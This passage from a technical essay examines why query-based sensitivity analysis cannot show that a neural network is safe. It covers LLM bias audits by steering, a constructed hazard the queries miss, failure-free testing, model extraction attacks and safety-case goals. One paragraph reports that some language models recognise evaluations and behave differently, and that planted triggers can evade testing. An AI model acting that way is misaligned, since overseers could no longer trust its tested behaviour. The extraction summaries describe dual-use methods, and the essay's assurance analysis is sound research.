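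The black-box score is the whole gap between two groups, whereas the slope is the change per unit of $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ covers two units, a straight line with a slope of 5 points implies a gap of 10 points between its ends. A difference in sign between the two scores is therefore more informative than a modest difference in size.

In admissions and diagnosis, both tests found little bias, with gaps below one percentage point for most models. This is a useful control because it shows that steering doesn't produce large scores in every task. In the other two tasks, the tests often gave different results. With stated gender, Llama's average probability of a "bad" credit rating was only 0.69 points lower for women than for men, but its white-box score was −5.11. Fin-Llama3 favoured men by 1.10 points in the black-box test but favoured women in the white-box test.

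### Changing the names

The black-box test may have missed a real bias, or steering may have created an effect that no text would produce. To find out which, Cyberey and colleagues ran another black-box test, this time replacing the stated gender in the credit profiles with a first name. They used United States birth records to find the proportion of girls among babies given each name, so they could vary the hint from strongly masculine through ambiguous to strongly feminine.

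The table shows the score for women minus the score for men, in percentage points, so a negative number means men received more "bad" ratings. The last two columns use steering vectors from different collections of text.

| Model | Stated gender | Names at least 90% one sex | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Steering, gendered sentences | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
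| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Llama, the gap was six times as large with the most strongly gendered names as with the words "female" and "male". For Fin-Llama3, using these names reversed the direction of the measured bias, which then matched the white-box result. These gaps appeared in ordinary outputs to ordinary text, so steering had detected a real bias that the first black-box test missed.

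The confirmation is weaker for the other two models. Ministral's gap grew, but one of its steering scores was smaller than the score for stated gender. Qwen's gap was slightly smaller with the most gendered names than with stated gender, so the first test had not missed any bias in that model. Qwen's measured bias also fell at the last step, although Cyberey and colleagues write that measured bias rises consistently as the ambiguous names drop out.

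Names also suggest age, ethnicity and class, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with gender. Llama's score more than tripled between the two columns of names, even though the names differ only slightly in how feminine or masculine they are. Cyberey and colleagues looked for side effects by calculating first-order Sobol indices for the other facts in the profile, such as credit history and length of employment. Adding names shifted these indices by up to 0.07, stating the gender by up to 0.02, and steering by no more than 0.01, so by this measure steering had the smallest side effects. However, the indices can reveal only changes in the influence of facts in the profile, so they would not show whether the steering vector had also introduced another idea, such as occupation.

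The trials gave a more awkward result. The table shows the conviction rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points. For "stated race", the researchers added a phrase such as "a black man" or "a white woman" to the text.

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
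| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

As Cyberey and colleagues emphasise, the black-box scores vary widely while the two steering scores always have the same sign. But for the three general-purpose models, both black-box tests show fewer convictions of black defendants and both steering tests show more. Changing the names resolved the question for credit, but no further change to the text resolved it here. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often associated a statement with a different group from the one on its label. This could explain the dialect results, but not the large gaps when the text states the defendant's race. Perhaps training has made the models cautious about condemning people from an explicitly named group. If so, the stated-race test measured a real behaviour that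 would disappear when the text only hints at race.

Each column of these tables reflects a choice of wording as well as a property of the model, so no single column measures only "the model's sensitivity to race" or "to gender". Results for a numerical network similarly depend on the choice of dither, range and fixed values, but those choices are easier to write down. An analyst should vary an abstract concept in several ways and report each result separately. When two ways of changing the text give conflicting results, as they did for Fin-Llama3 and Saul-7B, the conflict is also a finding about how the model responds.

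### Assumptions behind steering

Steering avoids the choice of words, but it assumes that the model represents a concept along a single direction, so that moving along it changes how much of the concept is present. Cyberey and colleagues cite evidence that many concepts work this way but that some need several dimensions. For those, one steering vector captures only part of the concept, and a low score could give false reassurance.

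The vector also depends on the texts it comes from. The dialect vector for the trials came from the same two collections as the defendants' statements, although the researchers kept the test statements separate, so it may represent informal speech as well as race. Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 when they built the vector instead from texts that people had written as themselves and as members of another racial group. Cyberey and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that the two vectors come from different layers and have different scales. Whatever the cause, an auditor with a limit of 10 points would fail the model with the first vector and pass it with the second.

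Another difficulty is choosing how large a push counts as $\lambda=1$. The researchers set this scale using separate validation texts, which may not resemble the cases in a real audit. A push that is too large could put the model in an internal state that no text would cause, much as independent sampling gave the fish network streams that could not exist.

The score is an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. A model passes the test for a concept that should not matter if the average slope stays below a small threshold. If steering towards "female" raised the risk rating of half the applicants and lowered that of the other half by the same amount, the average would be zero and the model would pass. An assessor should therefore also ask for the spread of slopes across cases. Steering also doesn't identify which words in a real application would trigger the effect, so after a high score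 someone still has to search for them with queries, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names.

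## What a finite number of queries leaves unknown

Queries alone cannot prove a rule about continuous inputs, so a search that finds no hazard may have missed one. How much of the input space could contain a missed hazard depends on how many inputs the network has, and a small made-up network is enough to illustrate this with numbers.

### A bump that the queries miss

Suppose a network sets the power of a heater from five readings, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each between 0 and 1, and any output above 1.2 is hazardous. Almost everywhere the output simply equals $x_1$, so it never exceeds 1. Around one point, $c=(0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6)$, the network adds a bump:

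$$y=x_1+\text{relu}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5}t_i-4\Big),\qquad t_i=\text{relu}\Big(1-\frac{|x_i-c_i|}{0.1}\Big)$$

Here $\text{relu}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each $t_i$ is 1 when its reading equals $c_i$ and falls to 0 once the reading is 0.1 away. At $c$ the bump reaches its full height of 1 and the output is 1.8. An ordinary network with 19 ReLU units in three hidden layers computes this function exactly, since $|z|=\text{relu}(z)+\text{relu}(-z)$.

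The bump appears only where the $t_i$ add up to more than 4, which means that the five distances $|x_i-c_i|$ add up to less than 0.1. With two inputs that region would be a diamond 0.2 across, with an area of $0.2^2/2$. With five inputs its volume is

$$\frac{0.2^5}{5!}=\frac{0.00032}{120}\approx 2.7\times10^{-6}$$

or 2.7 millionths of the input space. The hazardous part is smaller still, because near the edge of the bump the output stays below 1.2. It fills about 0.21 millionths, or one input in 4.8 million.

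One-at-a-time sweeps from the midpoint never reach the bump, because the other four inputs stay at 0.5 and every $c_i$ is at least 0.1 away from 0.5. The profile method also misses it, because it raises the other inputs together, while $c$ mixes high and low readings.

A Sobol study with 10,000 rows varies all the inputs at once and takes 70,000 queries. Each query has a 2.7 in a million chance of landing on the bump, so the chance that at least one does is at most 70,000 times that, or 19%. If none does, the estimated total-order indices of $x_2$ to $x_5$ are exactly zero, because replacing those readings never changes an output. Even perfect estimates would be close to zero. The variance of $x_1$ is 1/12 and the mean square of the bump is about $1.3\times10^{-7}$, so the true total-order index of each of the other four inputs is at most 0.00015%. An analyst who followed the usual practice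 would discard four inputs that can turn a safe output into a hazardous one.

With independent random queries, the chance that all $n$ of them miss a region of volume $V$ is $(1-V)^n$. It falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/V$, which for the bump is 1.1 million queries. Seeing an output above 1.2 takes far more:

| Queries | Number | Chance of touching the bump | Chance of a hazardous output |
|---|---|---|---|
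| Sweeps from the midpoint, 50 steps per input | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Sobol study, 10,000 rows | 70,000 | At most 19% | At most 1.5% |
| Random | 1.1 million | 95% | 21% |
| Random | 14.3 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

If no query lands on the bump, the answers are identical to those of a network without one, so no index, tree or set of rules calculated from them can distinguish the two networks. The rule "the output equals $x_1$" would have a fidelity of 99.9997%. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the outputs elsewhere give no information about where the bump is. A search that climbs towards higher outputs pushes $x_1$ towards 1, away from the bump.

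Spacing the queries carefully helps only to a limited extent, because each query can rule out only bumps centred close enough to reach it. Even with perfect placement, an analyst would need at least 123,000 queries to be certain of touching a bump of this size wherever it lay inside the input space. The number of input variables matters much more. With 20 of them, the same kind of bump would fill about $4\times10^{-33}$ of the space, and a 95% chance of touching it would take some $7\times10^{32}$ random queries.

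Training is unlikely to produce this exact shape, but trained networks do make mistakes in small regions close to inputs they handle correctly. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) notes that most of the best networks of the time gave wrong outputs after an image was changed too slightly for a person to notice. Conventional software also has faults that rarely cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. So a region like the bump is a realistic worry, and a finite set of clean answers does not settle whether a particular network has one.

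### A limit on how fast the output can change

Queries can miss the bump because the output can rise by 1 and fall back within a very short distance. If the analyst knew a bound on how quickly the output could change, each query would also constrain the outputs around it. The repeated-query test of Bilodeau and colleagues relied on such a bound, $L$.

Suppose the output can never change by more than $L$ times the largest change in any single input, and the analyst will accept an uncertainty of $\tau$ in the output. Each query then covers every input whose readings all lie within $\tau/L$ of its own. That region is a cube with sides of $2\tau/L$, and enough such cubes fill the whole input space. For $k$ inputs the number of queries is

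$$\left(\frac{L}{2\tau}\right)^k$$

With $L=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, each cube has sides of 0.1, so the grid has ten values per input and $10^5$ points for five inputs. That is a modest number of queries, and the result would hold for every possible input, with no element of chance. For twenty inputs, a grid with the same spacing has $10^{20}$ points, and querying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

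A tolerance of 0.5 is also rather loose for the heater. If the analyst queries the centre of each cube and every output equals $x_1$, the highest output on the grid is 0.95, so no output can exceed 1.45. This bound rules out an output of 1.8, but not one of 1.3, which would be hazardous. To show that nothing exceeds 1.2, the analyst needs 23 values per input, or 6.4 million queries.

All of this depends on the bound being true, and a bound of 10 is false for the heater network. On the side of the bump, moving a single reading changes the bump's value at a rate of 10. Moving all five together changes it at a rate of 50, and $x_1$ adds a rate of 1, so the correct bound is 51. The grid of 100,000 queries misses the bump. Its values for each input are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, so the queries nearest to $c$ differ from it by 0.05 in every reading. Those five differences add up to 0.25,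 which puts the queries well outside the bump. Every answer therefore equals $x_1$, and an analyst who assumed a bound of 10 would conclude that no output exceeds 1.45, when the network outputs 1.8 at $c$. With the correct bound and the same tolerance, the grid needs $51^5$ points, or about 345 million.

The analyst can't establish the bound from the queries alone. The difference between two answers gives a minimum for how fast the output changes somewhere between the two queries, but the output could change faster elsewhere. On the grid above, the steepest change between any two answers has a rate of exactly 1. More queries can raise that estimate but can't set an upper limit on the true rate, because a steeper and narrower bump could always fit between them.

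A crude calculation from the weights is enough to give an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, because a ReLU unit never enlarges a change in its incoming sum. For each layer, the analyst adds up the absolute weights entering each unit and takes the largest total, then multiplies these totals across the layers. For the heater network, the largest totals are 1, 20, 5 and 2, which gives a bound of 200. This bound is valid but almost four times too high, and with it the grid would need $200^5$ points, or 320 billion.

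A better use of the weights is to bound the outputs for a whole box of inputs at once, as validity interval analysis does. Wang and colleagues describe a related method that cuts the box in half whenever the calculated range is too wide to settle the question. Because the network's rate of change is limited, the calculated ranges tighten as the boxes shrink. But splitting also becomes much less efficient as the number of inputs grows, so networks with many inputs remain difficult to analyze even when white-box access removes the guesswork about $L$.

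Neural networks have one advantage over conventional software here. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the output of conventional software can jump when an input changes slightly, so nobody validating it can assume continuity. The weights of a ReLU network always set a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, though that limit may be too large to be useful.

### What failure-free testing supports

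Without a bound, the analyst can still make a weaker claim: that hazardous outputs are rare, instead of that there are none. Suppose each random trial fails with probability $p$. As Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set out in 1993, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

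If $n$ trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true probability were higher than $3/n$, a run of $n$ trials would have no failures less than 5% of the time.

Suppose an analyst submits 70,000 independent random inputs to the heater network and sees no output above 1.2. The analyst then claims that fewer than about one input in 23,000 is hazardous. The claim is true, since the actual figure is one in 4.8 million, even though the queries probably all missed the bump. But one in 4.8 million may be far too often for a controller. If the heater received ten new random sets of readings a second, it would reach a hazardous output about once every five and a half days. The 70,000 trials correspond to less than two hours of such operation.

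A system that acts only occasionally needs far fewer trials. If an emergency shutdown has to work on all but one in 1,000 demands, 3,000 successful trials are enough, and a developer can usually run that many.

#### The conditions of use

The rule applies only when test inputs are drawn in the same way as the inputs in service. If the heater spends 1% of its working life at a setting where the readings sit almost exactly at $c$, about 1% of its outputs are hazardous, regardless of what 70,000 evenly spread queries found. Safety engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each input occurs in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability measured under one profile does not carry over to another, and that nobody knew how to convert between them.

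Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. They define the failure probability as the share of wrong classifications, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Their calculation assumes independent trials, a network that no longer changes, and a constant operational profile. They list justifying these assumptions as an open problem. Readings from a real heater would fit the independence assumption poorly, because the temperature barely changes from one second to the next, so an hour of data contains far fewer independent trials than rows.

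Trials of language models may be unrepresentative for another reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. Someone who controls the training can also plant behaviour that appears only on a trigger so rare that no feasible number of queries would reveal it.

#### Very high reliability

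Testing becomes impractical for the most critical equipment. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed $10^{-9}$, a typical requirement for life-critical equipment. Its mean time to failure must be about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the permitted failure probability per input is $2.78\times10^{-15}$. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that figure requires about $10^{15}$ trials without a failure.

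Littlewood and Strigini explain why such requirements are so strict. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

They reach a similar limit by a different calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins with no knowledge at all, the chance that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will run for a further time $t$ is

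$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and an even chance of lasting $10^9$ hours requires $10^9$ hours of testing without failure. An observer who starts with more knowledge can claim more, but most of the confidence comes from that knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants an even chance of $10^6$ hours but will test for only $10^3$ essentially has to believe before the test that the system will last $10^6$ hours.

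Repairing faults as they are found does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli take a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed the first six bugs, and assume that the improvement continues at the same pace. Reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, which is a greater concern for a neural network because the usual repair is more training, which can change the output for any input. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after each retraining.

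According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such testing.

A query to a small network takes far less time than an hour of flight, so the limits of 1993 may no longer apply. Running $10^{15}$ trials takes about 32 years at a million queries a second, and less than two weeks at a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests. They also stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although other writers had often credited them with one. In their view, the doubt has shifted to other questions, such as whether the test equipment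 is trustworthy and whether the test oracle, the means of deciding if each output is correct, makes mistakes.

For the heater, the oracle is trivial, because anything above 1.2 is a failure. For a network that diagnoses heart attacks, somebody has to know the right answer for each patient, and no hospital has $10^{15}$ patients. The operational profile is even harder to get right, because supporting a claim of $10^{-15}$ per input requires a simulator that reproduces every dangerous situation that occurs even once in $10^{15}$ inputs. If the simulator omits a sensor fault that occurs once in a trillion inputs, a clean record supports a much weaker claim.

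Zhao and colleagues try to draw stronger conclusions by combining failure-free operation with other evidence. An assessor might begin with 90% confidence in some bound on the failure probability, based on how the developer built and checked the network. The method then finds the least favourable prior belief consistent with that statement and updates it using the record of failure-free operation. This avoids reading too much into a clean record, but the initial 90% confidence must be based on evidence other than the queries used for the update.

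### When queries recover the whole network

The argument from the bump assumes that the network could be almost any function. But a network of known size has a finite number of weights, and a finite number of well-chosen queries might in principle determine them all. The analyst could then calculate everything else, including a bound on the rate of change, and this approach works for some ReLU networks.

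Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network's weights as a secret key to be recovered by cryptanalysis. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is where some unit switches on or off. The change in slope there gives information about that unit's weights, so they could work out the network one layer at a time. In one case they recovered a network with 100,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, using about three million queries in less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by no more than about $3\times10^{-8}$ on any input, which is a far stronger result than any fidelity figure for a decision tree.

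The method works only if the analyst knows the network's architecture, can submit any input, and receives the complete numerical output, calculated with 64-bit precision. The activation functions also have to be piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, which rules out the logistic networks of the 1990s. An assessor given this much access might reasonably ask the developer for the weights instead.

Later work has relaxed some conditions and exposed other limits. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier attacks had in practice stalled after the third hidden layer. Their own attack used hundreds of millions of queries to get through eight hidden layers, with only eight units in each. It recovered more than 99% of the weights that could affect the output, but the missing weights still affected the output for 27% of inputs in one network and 25% in another. With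 16 units per layer, the full procedure stopped at the seventh layer. Liu and colleagues also identify "unreachable" weights, which affect some outputs but which their strategy cannot recover, however many queries it makes.

As of late 2026, results on recovering networks from queries are mixed. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, the analyst no longer has to know the architecture in advance. But Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, even with privileged access to its internals. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes existing query-based attacks as limited to fairly small or simple networks with high-precision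 arithmetic, and as not applicable to its own larger models, which use 16-bit numbers. Recovery from queries is therefore an exception that holds for small networks under favourable conditions, and it does not show what an assessor could do with a large one.

The search that Carlini and colleagues describe can fail even on a small network, such as the heater network. It looks for kinks along random lines and skips any stretch whose two ends have the same slope. The heater network has the same slope everywhere outside the bump, so the search will skip a stretch that passes through the bump unless one of the points it checks lands inside. If the search misses the bump, the analyst would recover the function $y=x_1$. Knowing the architecture would help a little, because that function needs far fewer than the network's 19 hidden units, and most of them would be unaccounted for.

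Units that hardly ever switch on or off are a known obstacle. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) studies the case in which the analyst sees only the predicted class. In the deeper layers of trained networks, some units stayed on, or stayed off, through very large numbers of queries. Making such a unit switch can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. The paper's solution is to build a copy that matches the original as long as those units remain in their usual state.

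This is good enough for someone who wants to steal a model, since the exceptions almost never arise. A safety engineer cares most about those exceptions. The unit that produces the bump is off for all but 2.7 inputs in a million, and every hazardous output the network has occurs on those few inputs. The usual definition of successful extraction also tolerates rare exceptions. Carlini and colleagues count two networks as equivalent if their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. With $\delta$ set to one in 100,000, the heater network is equivalent to a network that outputs $x_1$. They also report results for much stricter values of $\delta$, including zero, but they had the original weights to compare with the recovered ones. An assessor who can only query the network would have to check the copy with more queries, and those could miss the bump again.

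## Why sensitivity results fall short in a safety case

Kurd and Kelly discuss sensitivity analysis in only one sentence, judging it insufficient for G2, one of the goals in their outline of a safety case. They offer no proof and no example of a sensitivity analysis that misled anyone, so a reader has to reconstruct their argument from the rest of the paper.

### Five goals

Kurd and Kelly draw their outline in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which each claim branches into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. The top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical setting. It depends on four others:

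| Goal | Claim | Evidence that Kurd and Kelly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The network has correctly mapped its function | Decompositional analysis of units and weights |
| G3 | Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Limits on what learning can change |
| G4 | It tolerates faults in its inputs | Detecting and suppressing bad inputs |
| G5 | It does not create hazardous outputs | Output monitors or bounds |

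In G2, "correctly" means in agreement with the target function, which is the function the designers wanted. Kurd and Kelly accept a network that has learned only part of that function, provided its developers have identified and dealt with the hazards in that part. G3 mainly concerns networks that keep learning, where new training must not make correct answers wrong. In G4, a fault is an input outside the specified set. G4 is optional because whether such inputs can occur depends on the application.

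### Analysis and testing

Kurd and Kelly distinguish analytical arguments from arguments based on testing, following the British Ministry of Defence's standard for military software, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997). Testing means running the software and checking the results, while analysis means examining a description of the software, usually its code.

*Testing safety-critical software for the Def Stan 00-55 standard*, a brochure from LDRA, which sells analysis tools, gives examples of analysis. Control flow analysis checks the order in which instructions can run and finds any that never will. Information flow analysis, like sensitivity analysis, relates a program's input variables to its output variables, but it does so by examining the code.

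Such techniques reveal very little about a neural network. In the valve network from the first section, every query carries out every multiplication, so a single test runs all the code. Information flow analysis would correctly show that both sensor readings can affect the alarm, but this doesn't help find the false alarm at half-open. The code multiplies, adds and applies the logistic curve correctly, and the fault is in the nine numbers it uses. Kurd and Kelly make the same contrast, writing that the behaviour of ordinary software, unlike that of a network, is fully described and available for analysis.

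According to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, Def Stan 00-55 became obsolete on 29 April 2005 because people expected a companion standard, 00-56, to give guidance on software. That guidance "proved elusive", and the Ministry decided to bring 00-55 back. The GlobalSpec standards catalogue lists new versions from December 2014 and April 2016, with a title that refers to "programmable elements" instead of software.

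The distinction does not depend on the 1997 text. Yuan and Kelly use the same distinction in a small example safety argument, where a formal analysis and extensive testing support the claim that a hazard cannot occur.

### The argument step by step

With the goals and the standard in place, the argument against relying on sensitivity analysis goes like this:

1. A network may take on a safety-critical function only if a safety case shows that it is acceptably safe (G1).
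2. The safety case has to show that the network has correctly mapped its function (G2).
3. In a highly critical application, the arguments for correct behaviour must come from analysis as well as testing.
4. An analytical argument about a network's function requires a white-box view of the network.
5. Sensitivity analysis gives only a black-box view.
6. Sensitivity analysis is therefore not enough for G2.

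Safety engineers generally accept steps 1 and 3 as rules of their field. Step 5 is true by definition. Step 2 is a goal that Kurd and Kelly chose themselves and later revised.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Kurd and Kelly assert without justifying. They observe that ordinary networks scatter their behaviour incomprehensibly among the weights. This explains why people fall back on black-box methods, but not why those methods must fail.

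Sensitivity results fall short mostly because they rest on a finite set of queries. G2 is a claim about every specified input, and when inputs are continuous, queries alone normally cannot establish it. The small ReLU networks that Carlini and colleagues recovered are an exception, so step 4 is a sound rule for sensitivity analysis as people practise it, but not a theorem.

An assessor usually cannot count sensitivity results as test evidence either, because a test compares an output with an expected result, while a sensitivity analysis records how far the output moved and doesn't require anyone to know what it should have been. The 12,000 queries of a typical Sobol study could serve as tests only if the correct output were known for each one. Even then, the inputs would be drawn independently from chosen ranges, which is seldom how they occur in service. Without further work, sensitivity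 results therefore support neither of the two arguments that the standard asks for.

Some of Kurd and Kelly's other claims also lack support. Their 2003 paper defines "acceptably safe" as meeting their criteria, so it gives no independent evidence that the criteria cover every way a network could become dangerous.

### From a correct function to a safe one

*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007), a later journal paper, tries to fill that last gap by listing the faults and failures that each goal should catch. For G2, the faults include wrong weights, missing connections and an unsuitable structure. One of the failures is an output that jumps as the inputs change. Sensitivity analysis could find a steep change of this kind, but it could not show that there are none.

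They also changed the wording of G2. The network must now have *safely* mapped its function, meaning that developers have mitigated or controlled the potential hazards in the way it turns inputs into outputs. Neither paper uses symbols for this, but they make the difference plain. With $f_N$ for the network's function and $h$ for the desired one, as before, let $H(x)$ be the set of outputs that would be hazardous when the input is $x$. Then for every specified input $x$, G2 requires

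$$f_N(x)=h(x)\ \text{ in 2003},\qquad f_N(x)\notin H(x)\ \text{ in 2007}$$

Suppose the valve alarm only calls a technician, and the only danger is that the sensors disagree by a large amount and no alarm sounds. The false alarm at half-open and the missing alarm at readings of 0 and 0.4 both violate the 2003 version of G2. The false alarm does not violate the 2007 version, but the missing alarm does if a gap of 0.4 is large enough to be dangerous.

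The new version is more realistic, because developers often choose a network precisely when nobody can write down $h$ in full. But it is still a claim about every specified input, so sensitivity analysis can't establish it either.

G5 is the goal that black-box evidence can properly support. The 2003 paper suggested output monitors and bounds, and the 2007 paper adds that arguments for this goal may be black-box. For instance, a limiter that caps the heater network's output at 1.2 removes every hazardous output, including those on the bump that the queries missed. The engineer has to show that the limiter works but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

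Kurd, Kelly and Austin also recommend a black-box approach at the start of development, when engineers list the hazards the whole system might face. They still prefer white-box arguments overall, and they propose networks built from readable rules to make such arguments possible. So they object to using sensitivity analysis as the proof that a network computes a correct or safe function, but not to black-box evidence in general.

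*Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, 2002) describes three ways to argue that a hazardous software failure is acceptable. The developer can show that the failure is absent, that its probability is low enough, or that the system detects and handles it. Showing that the failure is absent requires analysis if the network has continuous inputs. Random testing can support a claim of low probability if the developer also knows how inputs are distributed in service. A limiter supports the claim that the system handles the failure. Much of the disagreement over black-box evidence goes away once the developer specifies which of these claims the safety case makes.

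### Does ordinary software get an easier ride?

Kurd and Kelly seek assurance for neural networks comparable to that for conventional software. This is their response to the objection that it is unfair to demand more of a network when assessors accept conventional software partly because it passes its tests. They admit that analytical arguments are difficult for conventional software too, mainly because it is hard to show that developers have found all the hazards.

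In ordinary software, the code also helps testers decide what to test. A tester can find the branch that handles a failed sensor and write a test for it, but a network has no such branch. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, mention a substitute called neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's units the tests activate. They add that researchers dispute whether it is an appropriate criterion. The valve network shows why one might doubt it. The four combinations of fully open and fully closed switch both hidden units on and off, but none reveals the false alarm in the middle.

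The objection still has some force, because Kurd and Kelly demand both kinds of argument for high-criticality applications, and many networks will never be used in them. If one failure per thousand demands is tolerable, a few thousand failure-free trials may be all the evidence of correct behaviour an assessor needs. Such a safety case needs neither analysis of the weights nor sensitivity analysis.

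### White-box evidence can be wrong too

The connection-weights formula uses every weight of the valve network, yet it scored both sensors at zero. Decompositional rules may also not match the network in use. Evaluations of newer white-box methods for image networks don't fully agree. Jia and colleagues cite one in which plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights influential regions of an image, both passed the researchers' checks. Another evaluation they cite named Grad-CAM, but not gradients, among the most reliable methods.

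All this weakens the example that Kurd and Kelly chose, since they recommended decompositional methods for G2, but it weakens the argument less. Under step 4, a white-box view is necessary but need not be sufficient. The weights also allow proofs, such as those from Thrun's validity interval analysis, which hold even if the network is hard to read.

Weaver and colleagues give another reason to want evidence from inside the network. They judge evidence by its relevance to the claim, its coverage (the proportion of the claim it addresses) and its independence from the other evidence. They warn that two items that each cover 50% of a claim do not necessarily cover all of it together. A profile plot, a Sobol index and a decision tree are not three independent pieces of evidence if they all come from queries that missed the same region, because they share that blind spot. A proof from the weights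 would not share it, though it might have faults of its own.

This reply weakens as networks grow. Jia and colleagues cite a survey of formal methods, some of which scale to networks with millions of neurons. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect such methods to struggle with large general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks causally, so safety arguments that depend on understanding the components cannot fully apply.

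The objection is largely right about those models, because no one can yet use access to the weights to construct the analytical argument that G2 needs. But the conclusion about sensitivity analysis still holds. If neither approach can establish G2, Kurd and Kelly's criteria would rule out using the model in highly critical roles, whatever its developers had learned from queries.

### Hazards that need no explanation

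Some hazards have little to do with what a network has learned. One is a late output, which Weaver and colleagues treat as a separate class of failure. Developers can rule it out by calculating the longest time the software could take to run. This may be even easier for a feed-forward network than for ordinary software, because the network does the same arithmetic for every input. Another hazard is an output that is dangerous whatever the input, such as one that sends too much power to a heater.

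Kurd and Kelly can accept all of this, and G5 already incorporates it. An output bound works when the hazardous set $H$ is the same for every input, but in the valve network $H$ depends on the input. "No alarm" is usually the right output and is dangerous only when the sensors disagree, so no limit on the output can separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. A monitor could compare the two readings directly and sound the alarm, but then the plant would not need the network.

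Many proposed uses of networks resemble the valve alarm more than the heater. A medical network that reports "ready" or "not ready" has two ordinary outputs, and either is harmful when given for the wrong patient. If a simple monitor could identify those patients, the hospital would have little reason to buy the network. Black-box protection is therefore more convincing for hazards peripheral to a network's task than for mistakes in the task itself.

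### Explanations in a hospital safety case

Jia and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean it has to be urgently reinserted, and removing it too late exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction be "timely".

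They chose a convolutional network because it outperformed models that are easier to interpret. It scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They then used explanations as evidence at three points in a safety argument drawn in Goal Structuring Notation.

Jia and colleagues trained two networks, one with and one without data from patients who had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours. The networks disagreed about one test patient, and the one trained with that group was wrong. A method for estimating the influence of each training case found three patients from the group among the 15 cases that most harmed the prediction, and the researchers left the whole group out of the training data.

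**Clinical association.** A white-box method called DeepLIFT scored each input by comparing the network's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference patient. The top inputs included the patient's level of sedation and the oxygen concentration, which agrees with a published checklist for weaning. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero.

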